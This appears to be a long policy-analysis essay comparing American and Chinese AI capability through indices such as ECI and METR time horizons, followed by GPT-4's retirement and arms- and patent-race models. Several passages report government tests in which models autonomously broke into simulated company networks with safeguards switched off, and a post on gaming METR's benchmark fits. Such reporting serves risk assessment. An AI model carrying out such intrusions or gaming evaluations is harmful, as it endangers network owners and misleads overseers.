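METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures capability in human working time, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of the same shape as the ECI's, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which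 the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the time a person would need, not how long GPT-5 worked. METR (2026) found that the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In one test, which counts for 15 per cent of the index, other AI models help grade the work by comparing reports in pairs, and the results are converted into an Elo rating, as used in chess. These ratings change when new models are added to the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it enters the index. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 earns a quarter of the test's marks.

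An average can hide uneven performance across different kinds of task. In figures collected by the machine-learning writer Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

### The gap in points and in months

| Index and date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 | 8 months |
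| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 | Qwen3.7 Max, 56.6 | 4.8 | about 3 months |
| ECI, summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 | 3–4 months |

The December scores come from Epoch AI, which also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The American model o3 had passed 145.3 in April 2025, eight months earlier. The June scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) and use an older version of the index. Qwen3.7 Max was level with GPT-5.4, which was then about three months old.

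The SCSP figures mentioned earlier give a gap of five points for Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so five points is just over four months of progress. Kimi K3 was also about level with GPT-5.5, which had come out three months earlier.

That gap has probably widened. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score by September. If no Chinese model has overtaken Kimi K3 since July, the lag in early December was more than seven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be up to nine months.

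Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported one of around 3 per cent. On a scale like the ECI, a percentage gap is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. Kimi K3's score of 158 is 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5's 163. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 instead of 130, the same two models would score 28 and 33, a gap of 15 per cent.

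METR's data cannot be used to compare current American and Chinese models. The last Chinese model in its update log is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Its method resembles the ECI's, but it estimates a difficulty for each question, uses one slope for all questions and weights the fields equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times out of ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

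Different tests put the same model anywhere from two to eight months behind:

| Basis | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | 3–6 months |
| UK tests of single cyber skills | 5 months |
| UK simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's five fields | 8 months |

The Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's statement, and the two British results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI's figure deserves more trust than the one in the first row because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results.

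The American lead also varied greatly by field. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's cyber benchmark, DeepSeek scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.

Governments watch these scores closely. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a joint British and American assessment of its hacking ability appeared a week later. Capability does better than company spending on the test of whether a rival responds to it, although publishing an assessment is a much weaker reaction than building something.

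### Why the scores mislead

A test score stops measuring models' capability well once they can do nearly all of the test's tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the width of that interval equals 16 months of progress, which is more than the longest lag between Chinese and American models that Epoch AI has recorded.

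A model's measured capability can change even when the model does not. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR (2026) adds that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. A count of tanks can also be wrong, but it doesn't depend on a choice of test tasks or fitted curve.

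Replacing a saturated test helps for a while. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

Developers can also train for the tests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that nobody should draw conclusions about the United States and China from the 14 samples that decided some of METR's estimates. It also shows how fragile the fit was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved nearly 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

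Private tests are harder to train for. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On CAISI's private software test, they scored 44 and 60. The gap would be wider on the private test if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, but the private test is also more difficult and may separate the two models better for that reason.

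Any index covers only the models that testers can access. OpenAI was already assessing Astra in August 2026, before its release, and could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of its cyber risk scale. If American developers hold a finished model back for three months and Chinese developers for one, a seven-month lag between releases means a nine-month lag between finished models. A government that relies on public scores would underestimate its rival by an amount that depends on how long the rival chooses to hold its models back.

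### A general score and a strategic ability

In December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

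The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But these conditions don't explain why one generation always failed and the next always succeeded.

A steady rise in a general score can produce such a jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the attack in 72 per cent of attempts. That per-step improvement equals a little over 400 points on CAISI's scale, less than the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but any long chain of steps works in a similar way.

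Kimi K3 shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. The most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. If the results had followed the two slopes given earlier, a model five ECI points behind the American models would have succeeded on 10 to 16.

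On The Last Ones, an easier simulated network with a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so Kimi K3 was three months behind by that measure.

A modeller who wants the state variable to track harm can use a narrower score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the general index's difficulty and slope for each benchmark but calculates each model's capability only from benchmarks in one field, such as software or mathematics. A separate version for cyber adds further tests. AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks alone. Narrow scores are noisier because they rest on fewer tests. For example, Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

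### A runaway race that looks steady

Richardson's test of 1909–13 asked whether the yearly increase in arms grows with the total. For AI, the answer depends on the scale. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and the index rises by 14 points a year, as both roughly have. The last column applies the ECI formula to a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty (145.4) and slope:

| Year | Training compute | Capability index | Benchmark score |
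|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 130 | 4% |
| 1 | 5 | 144 | 43% |
| 2 | 25 | 158 | 93% |
| 3 | 125 | 172 | 99.6% |

For the same models, compute grows faster and faster, the index rises at a constant rate, and the benchmark score levels off, which makes the race look settled.

The algebra shows what happens to Richardson's coefficients. Take two identical rivals without grievances, and let x be the compute of each. His equation becomes

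dx/dt = (k − a)x

which is a runaway race if k is greater than a. Now replace compute with an index that rises by a fixed amount for every multiplication of compute:

z = m ln x + n

Here m and n are constants that set the size of a point and the starting level. The index then changes at the rate

dz/dt = (m/x) × dx/dt = m(k − a)

The right-hand side contains no z, so the index rises in a straight line. A researcher who fitted Richardson's equation to the index would find that reaction and fatigue cancel exactly and that a constant grievance of m(k − a) drives all the growth. Growth caused by the rivals' fear of each other would look like the effect of grievance only because the researcher took a logarithm.

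If the rivals differ, with index scores z and w, the first one's equation is

dz/dt = m(k e^((w − z)/m) − a)

For a small gap this is close to m(k − a) + k(w − z). Each side now reacts to the gap between them, as in the version that Richardson rejected because it always settles. Here the gap closes while both scores keep rising at a constant rate.

Moving the zero point is less of a problem. If Epoch AI added q points to every score, k and a would stay the same, but the grievance would change by −(k − a)q. A grievance estimated from index scores therefore depends partly on the decision to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130.

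Whether a lead is growing also depends on the scale. At recent rates, a five-point rise in ECI and a doubling of METR's horizon each take about 130 days. Suppose the leader's horizon is two hours and the follower's is one. A year later, at that rate, they are about 14 and 7 hours. The gap has grown from one hour to seven, but on the index it is still five points. A government will therefore react more and more strongly if it fears the difference in hours, but not if it watches the index.

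*General capability* argues that no measure of capability has a natural scale. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If so, using a linear equation in index points requires evidence that governments respond to those points, and the good fit of a straight line to past scores is not such evidence.

### What a lag keeps and what it loses

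Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids the choice between compute and its logarithm, because any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order leaves the lag unchanged. If the leader had the follower's present score eight months ago, it also had the logarithm or square of that score eight months ago.

A lag measured in time still depends on the choice of tests, as the range for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. It also depends partly on the scale, because developers release models at intervals and two models seldom have exactly the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the leader's next weaker model, which overestimates the lag, or from its next stronger one, which underestimates it. The alternative is to fit a smooth line through each country's scores, but a line that is straight on one scale curves on another.

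A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the lead is in capability. Models without reasoning improved by 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of about 8 points.

The gap in points and the lag in time diverge most when capability jumps suddenly. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag stays the same that day because the release doesn't change the date when the leader passed the follower's current level. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points and four months on average in early 2026. At the usual pace, models would take seven months to gain 8 points. The jump in American models that spring, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, may explain part of the difference between four months and seven.

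If neither country released anything for a year, the lag would grow by 12 months while the gap in capability stayed the same. A lag is also a single number for two countries, so it cannot replace both x and y in Richardson's equations. It can show which country is ahead, but not whether both are speeding up.

### Quality and copies

An index score describes one copy of a model, but the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power located within its borders as China does. If both countries ran equally demanding models on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about seven copies for each one in China, even if the models were equally good.

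Models with similar scores can need very different amounts of hardware to run each copy. Willison (2026) points out that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 63 times as many parameters. In AISI's tests, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same budget would cover about 71 times as many runs with DeepSeek. Prices include profit and discounts, so they are only a rough guide to the chips needed.

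More attempts can sometimes make up for lower quality. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the best model completed it in seven of ten. If attempts are independent, the best model has a 91 per cent chance of at least one success in two attempts, while Kimi K3 needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance. Eleven copies of Kimi K3 are therefore worth about one copy of the best model on this task.

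That exchange rate does not carry over to other tasks. Nothing in the Zero Energy results suggests that more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have broken in. But once a model can break in, the number of copies matters a great deal. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, so a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Multiplying quality by copies to get a single state variable assumes a fixed exchange rate between them, which these results contradict, so it is safer to keep quality and number of copies as separate variables for each country.

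Anyone with suitable chips can run a model whose weights are open. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. The number of copies of an open-weight Chinese model can therefore exceed the number that China's own chips can run.

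## What became of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for almost a year no other model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, first from ChatGPT and then from the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

### From release to retirement

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9 to GPT-4's 125.8, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In late March, Claude 3 Opus also took first place in the Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4 had regained first place by 12 April. Willison (2024) remarked that it had taken everyone else a year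 to catch up with GPT-4.

Open-weight models took longer. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July, 16 months after GPT-4's release. The delay is shorter measured against OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.7, four points less than the original. Meta's Llama 3 70B passed that version in April 2024.

On 30 April 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o, according to *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread in its developer forum. Engadget's *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture* reports that OpenAI considered GPT-4o better at writing, coding and science. One user in the forum wrote that the model ChatGPT called GPT-4 had been GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, since November 2023, about a year and a half before the replacement.

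Developers could still use GPT-4 through the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* reports that the original version closed on 26 March 2026 and that the June 2023 version was due to close on 23 October. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI went ahead with the October shutdown. GPT-4 is therefore no longer available through the standard API, although OpenAI may in some cases let a customer keep using a retired model on dedicated capacity.

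### The falling price of the same work

GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is a 300-fold drop in input price in the 23 months after GPT-4's release, or about 20-fold a year. Developers seldom cut an old model's price by much and instead release a cheaper model, so the price of GPT-4-level performance fell more than the price of GPT-4 itself.

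The price falls faster for some tasks than for others. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, while the yearly fall for other tasks and levels of performance ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

*The Price of Progress* estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. One possible reason for the difference is that the price of an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. If a reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves.

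*Prices Tumble* attributes the fall in prices partly to more efficient models and partly to a price war among providers. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms account for a factor of three a year. If so, cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for the remaining factor of roughly two or three in a total fall of 5- to 10-fold. A government that runs models on its own chips gains nothing from a seller's thinner margins, so the chip time needed for a given task is a better measure for it than the market price.

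### GPT-5 and the pace of turnover

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it led the index for 61 days. That was longer than most, since the median lead after GPT-4's was about seven weeks. Comparing 61 days with 352 suggests that turnover has become almost six times as fast, but other comparisons of the two models give smaller figures:

| Days from release until | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
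| Any model scored higher | 352 | 61 | 5.8 |
| Another company's model scored higher | 352 | 103 | 3.4 |
| A model scored clearly higher | 548 | 259 | 2.1 |
| An open-weight model scored higher | 497 | 256 | 1.9 |
| The model left ChatGPT | 778 | 190 | 4.1 |
| The original version left the API | 1,108 | 491 | 2.3 |

The first four rows follow from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data. "Clearly higher" means that the new model's whole confidence interval lies above the old model's. OpenAI's o1-mini was the first model to score clearly higher than GPT-4, in September 2024, and GPT-5.5 was the first to score clearly higher than GPT-5, in April 2026. The date GPT-5 left ChatGPT is from OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. GPT-5's API access is due to end on 11 December 2026.

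GPT-5 lost first place to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro by half a point, so the first row partly measures how often companies release new versions. The third row is a better guide to technical progress. Its ratio of 2.1 is close to the speedup in the index itself, whose growth rose from 6 points a year to 14. Turnover is probably about twice as fast as it was, but this comparison depends heavily on GPT-4, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls an outlier at launch.

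Leads last longer if we count companies instead of models. OpenAI held first place for 216 days, from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. If we count countries, the lead has not changed hands, because American companies made GPT-4 and all 17 models that led the index after it, up to June 2026. A two-country arms race model that assumed a typical lead of seven weeks would make the balance between the countries look far less stable than it has been.

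### Lost ability, lost rank and lost price

Calling GPT-4 obsolete could mean that its ability, its rank or its price fell. Its ability did not fall, because a model's weights are numbers in a file, and an exact copy running on the same software can do in 2026 what it did in 2023. A model's owner decides whether to retire it and can reverse that decision. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). By the time OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day. Chips that serve an old model cannot serve a better one at the same time, so a company has good reason to retire a model that still works.

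GPT-4's rank fell because other models improved, much as Dreadnought lowered the standing of older battleships without damaging them. Its price fell because other companies could supply the same work for less.

If x in the stock equation is the capability of a country's best model, δ should be zero, because a country that stops training still has that model. The rival's progress already appears in the rival's own variable, y, so δ doesn't need to account for it.

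Suppose countries A and B both have a model that scores 150, and only B keeps improving its model, by 14 points a year. After a year B leads by 14 points. A modeller who also subtracts 14 points from A's score for obsolescence would count B's progress twice and get a lead of 28.

### Which loss matters to a rival state

Until defences improve, an old model can still do the harm it could do at release. The ECI's formula can illustrate this if D stands for the difficulty of breaking into a computer system instead of that of a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in, and the slope is 0.15. If defenders make the system 14 points harder to attack in a year, which is how fast the best models have improved, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If they manage only 7 points, it falls to 26 per cent, and if they do nothing, it stays at 50. The model's rank could fall equally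 far in all three cases, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model still is.

Newer models can help with defence. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 announced special access for approved defenders to find security flaws and test fixes. An old model then becomes less dangerous, but only to organisations that install the fixes.

Rank matters when the two sides' models compete directly, for example when one side uses its model to find flaws before the other side's model can fix them. A government whose best model falls behind in such a contest is worse off, even though the model works as well as before. But when one American model overtakes another, the change matters to a rival state mainly because the best American model is now better.

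The fall in price matters mainly because it affects who can attack. If the cost of running a model falls 300-fold, groups that could not have afforded one attempt may be able to afford many. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A rival state with good models of its own gains little from this, but it has to defend against many more potential attackers.

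Withdrawing GPT-4 did nothing to stop this spread. OpenAI could close access to GPT-4 because it had never published the weights, but Meta cannot recall downloaded copies of Llama 3.1 405B, which scores three points higher than GPT-4 did.

### What to carry forward

A country that deleted all its models more than a few months old would lose little, because they add little to its newest one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the budget models of August 2026 match the previous quarter's flagship on most agentic and professional benchmarks.

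The same paper also provides evidence that a collection of models can perform better than its best member. The leading models of 2026 are good at different tasks, so software that sends each task to the most suitable model does better than any one model alone. This supports having several current models, but not counting old ones. Suppose the newest model solves 80 per cent of a set of tasks and an old one solves 40 per cent. If the newest can solve everything the old one can, adding the old one gains nothing. If their failures were independent and someone could tell which answers were right, the two together would solve 88 per cent. Successive models probably fail on many of the same tasks, so the real gain is likely to be much smaller than 8 points.

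The compute spent on an old model also quickly becomes a worse measure of what a country can do. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.0, five points more than GPT-4, with about a twenty-third of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The compute needed therefore fell about sixfold a year. This is one rough data point, because Phi-4 is unusually efficient and GPT-4's compute is uncertain, but it matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

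Chips, data and methods carry over to later models. OpenAI could reuse the chips that trained GPT-4 and what its staff had learned. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used about three times as much training compute. Compute alone would explain only a small part of that gain, so most of it must have come from better data and methods, including those that made reasoning models possible. An old model can also help build its successor by writing training data or code, but a modeller should then count the data and code, not the old model itself.

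A model of the race should therefore track each country's chips, which depreciate, and its know-how and data, which leak, from year to year, and use these to calculate the capability of its best model each year. It should also separately track the most harmful thing that any openly available model can do. The size of the largest training run was a poor state variable partly because it can never fall, but this measure should never fall, because nobody can recall published weights. The model also needs a variable for defences, because only better defences can reduce the danger.

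## Race models with a finish line

The stock equations used so far describe races that never end. Many other models assume that progress accumulates until one side reaches a decisive threshold and wins, which ends the race. The state variable is then each side's remaining distance to the threshold. A country that has completed 990 of 1,000 steps is in the same position as one that has completed 90 of 100, because both have 10 steps left, even though the first has accumulated eleven times as much.

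Economists developed these models to study patent races, in which companies work on the same invention and the first to finish gets the patent.

### How a small lead can settle a race

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players at known distances from a finishing line. Each pays to move forward, and the first to arrive takes the whole prize. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition changes its pace only at the start, if at all.

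The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* shows why with a simplified version. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1 or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7. Suppose A is two steps from the finish, B is three steps away, and A moves first. A takes one step. If B then takes two, it is still one step short, and A finishes on the next turn. B cannot win, so it stands still, and A continues at the slow, cheap pace it would have chosen alone.

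B doesn't move because A could speed up. If both start three steps from the finish line and A moves first, A spends only 3 in total, but it must be able to spend 5 in case B starts racing. Someone tracking only spending would see that A spends little and B spends nothing, but would miss the reserve that keeps B out of the race.

In Harris and Vickers's model, the winner depends on each player's distance from the finish line, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress.

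Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, ask when a firm that is behind stays in the race. In their simplest model, the state variable is experience, meaning the time a firm has spent on research, and the chance of a discovery rises with it. If the race is profitable for one firm but not for two, the slightest head start drives the other firm out. The follower leaves because it can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival.

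The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Research may come in stages, so that a lucky follower completes the first stage before a more experienced leader. Or each firm may see the other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader reacts. This secrecy keeps followers in the race, but as the delay shrinks to zero, they drop out unless the firms are exactly level.

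### What a lead does to effort

Fudenberg and colleagues' model with delayed information serves as a worked example. In each period, both sides choose simultaneously whether to stand still, walk (one step, at a cost of 1) or sprint (two steps, at a cost of 3). The first to complete all the steps wins a prize, here worth 20. If both finish in the same period, the one with more steps wins. If they are level, a coin toss decides.

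Let the leader be four steps from the finish:

| Follower's distance behind the leader | Leader's expected spending this period | Follower's expected spending this period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One step | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Two steps or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the sides are level, both sprint and finish together after two periods. Each spends 6 for an even chance of winning 20, so each has an expected profit of 4.

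When the follower is one step behind, both sides choose randomly between walking and sprinting. If the leader always walked, the follower would sprint and catch up. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up, and the leader would then do better to walk. A sprint costs the follower 3 and helps only if the leader walks, which leaves the two level with three steps to go, a position worth 4 to each. The follower therefore breaks even on a sprint if the leader walks three times out of four.

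The follower's choice must also leave the leader indifferent between sprinting and walking. If the leader sprints, it can expect 15 when the follower stands still and 14 when the follower sprints. If it walks, it can expect 16 when the follower stands still and 3 when the follower sprints. The two options have the same expected payoff when the follower sprints one time in twelve.

One step of progress therefore raises the leader's expected profit from 4 to about 15 and cuts the follower's to zero, so both sprint when they are level. Doubling the prize would make a leader one step ahead sprint about four times out of five, but a follower two steps behind would still give up.

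In Richardson's equations, a country builds more when its rival has more. But in this model, the follower cuts its spending by more than 90% when the leader gains one step. A researcher who fitted Richardson's equations to such a race would find a negative reaction coefficient, even though each side watches the other closely.

The follower gives up completely in this example only because luck plays no part. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a race with two stages, where chance affects how long each stage takes. The leader does more research than the follower, and both try harder if the follower catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reaches similar results in a race described only by the gap between the two sides.

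### Knowledge that wears out

Empirical studies of companies often find the opposite pattern. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, cites research on disk drives and high-end computers in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder. His model explains this by letting past research help a firm directly. Each firm has a stock of knowledge z, which grows with its research effort u and depreciates:

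dz/dt = u − δz

This is the equation for a stock of tanks or chips, with effort in place of purchases. The finish is a discovery that happens at a random time. At any moment, a firm's chance of making it, per unit of time, is

h = αu + γz^ψ

where α and γ set how much current effort and accumulated knowledge matter. The exponent ψ (psi) is 1 if each unit of knowledge adds equally to the chance, and above 1 if knowledge has increasing returns.

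If γ is zero, knowledge is useless, so neither firm can be ahead and both always make the same effort. If γ is positive and ψ is 1, the follower always spends more than the leader. The leader can save money because its existing knowledge may produce the discovery even if it does little new research. Depreciation also helps the follower, because the firm with more knowledge loses more of it. With equal effort and a depreciation rate δ of 0.2, only 55 per cent of a head start would remain after three years.

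The follower's extra effort is usually not enough to win. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower works harder throughout and narrows the gap, but the leader still wins 72 per cent of the time.

With increasing returns, a follower may hold back until it has built up enough knowledge of its own. Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 parameter combinations, half of them with ψ = 2. In that half, the follower outspent the leader at every stage in only 13 per cent of cases.

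The formula for h adds effort and knowledge, so a firm with enough knowledge could stop work and still win. Doraszelski notes that if the formula multiplied them instead, the leader would have more reason to keep working. AI seems closer to the multiplied case, since a better training method produces nothing until someone uses computing power to run it. His result is therefore weak support for expecting an AI leader to ease off.

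He also varies what the loser gets. If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm prefers to let the other pay for it, and the race becomes a waiting game. Leaks of know-how would likewise give AI developers more reason to wait.

### Races for a new weapon

Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) applies the theory to states. The state variable is each country's progress towards a new weapon. Research spending speeds up that progress, and the first country to complete the weapon wins. One of her examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, it might have devalued much of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, as Dreadnought devalued older battleships.

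In *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998), countries spend most when they are level and the leader outspends the laggard, as in Grossman and Shapiro's patent race. But in Koubi's 1999 article on the same subject, the laggard outspends the leader. Heavy spending by a laggard is therefore not enough to show whether a race has a finish line.

American and Soviet history counts against the prediction that laggards give up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the United States expanded its missile and space programmes after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. These events show that the laggards persisted, but not that they outspent the leaders.

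States have two good reasons to stay in a race that companies would leave. The second country to get nuclear weapons can still deter the first, whereas the second inventor gets no patent. A state that drops out may also face a stronger enemy, which is worse than winning nothing, as a company would. If winning is worth 20 and losing is worth −20, a state is competing for a difference of 40. In the worked example, though, higher stakes alone don't keep a follower in the race once it is two steps behind, so the value of coming second is probably the better explanation.

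### Two models of an AI race

The best-known model of an AI race has a finish line, but capability does not build up over time. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

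Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

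| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Disaster becomes less likely when capability matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher μ) and when teams are less hostile. It is least likely when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has reason to cut safety.

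This model describes how much risk teams take at the finish. Each team's capability is fixed, so capability is not a state variable in the sense used here. Teams cannot catch up, buy chips or learn from a rival, so the model cannot show how a growing lead affects their behaviour over time.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) again uses the number of development steps a team has completed as its state variable. The first team to complete a fixed number of steps wins a large prize. A careful team takes one step per round and pays for safety. A careless team pays nothing for safety and takes s steps per round, where s now stands for speed and is greater than 1, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

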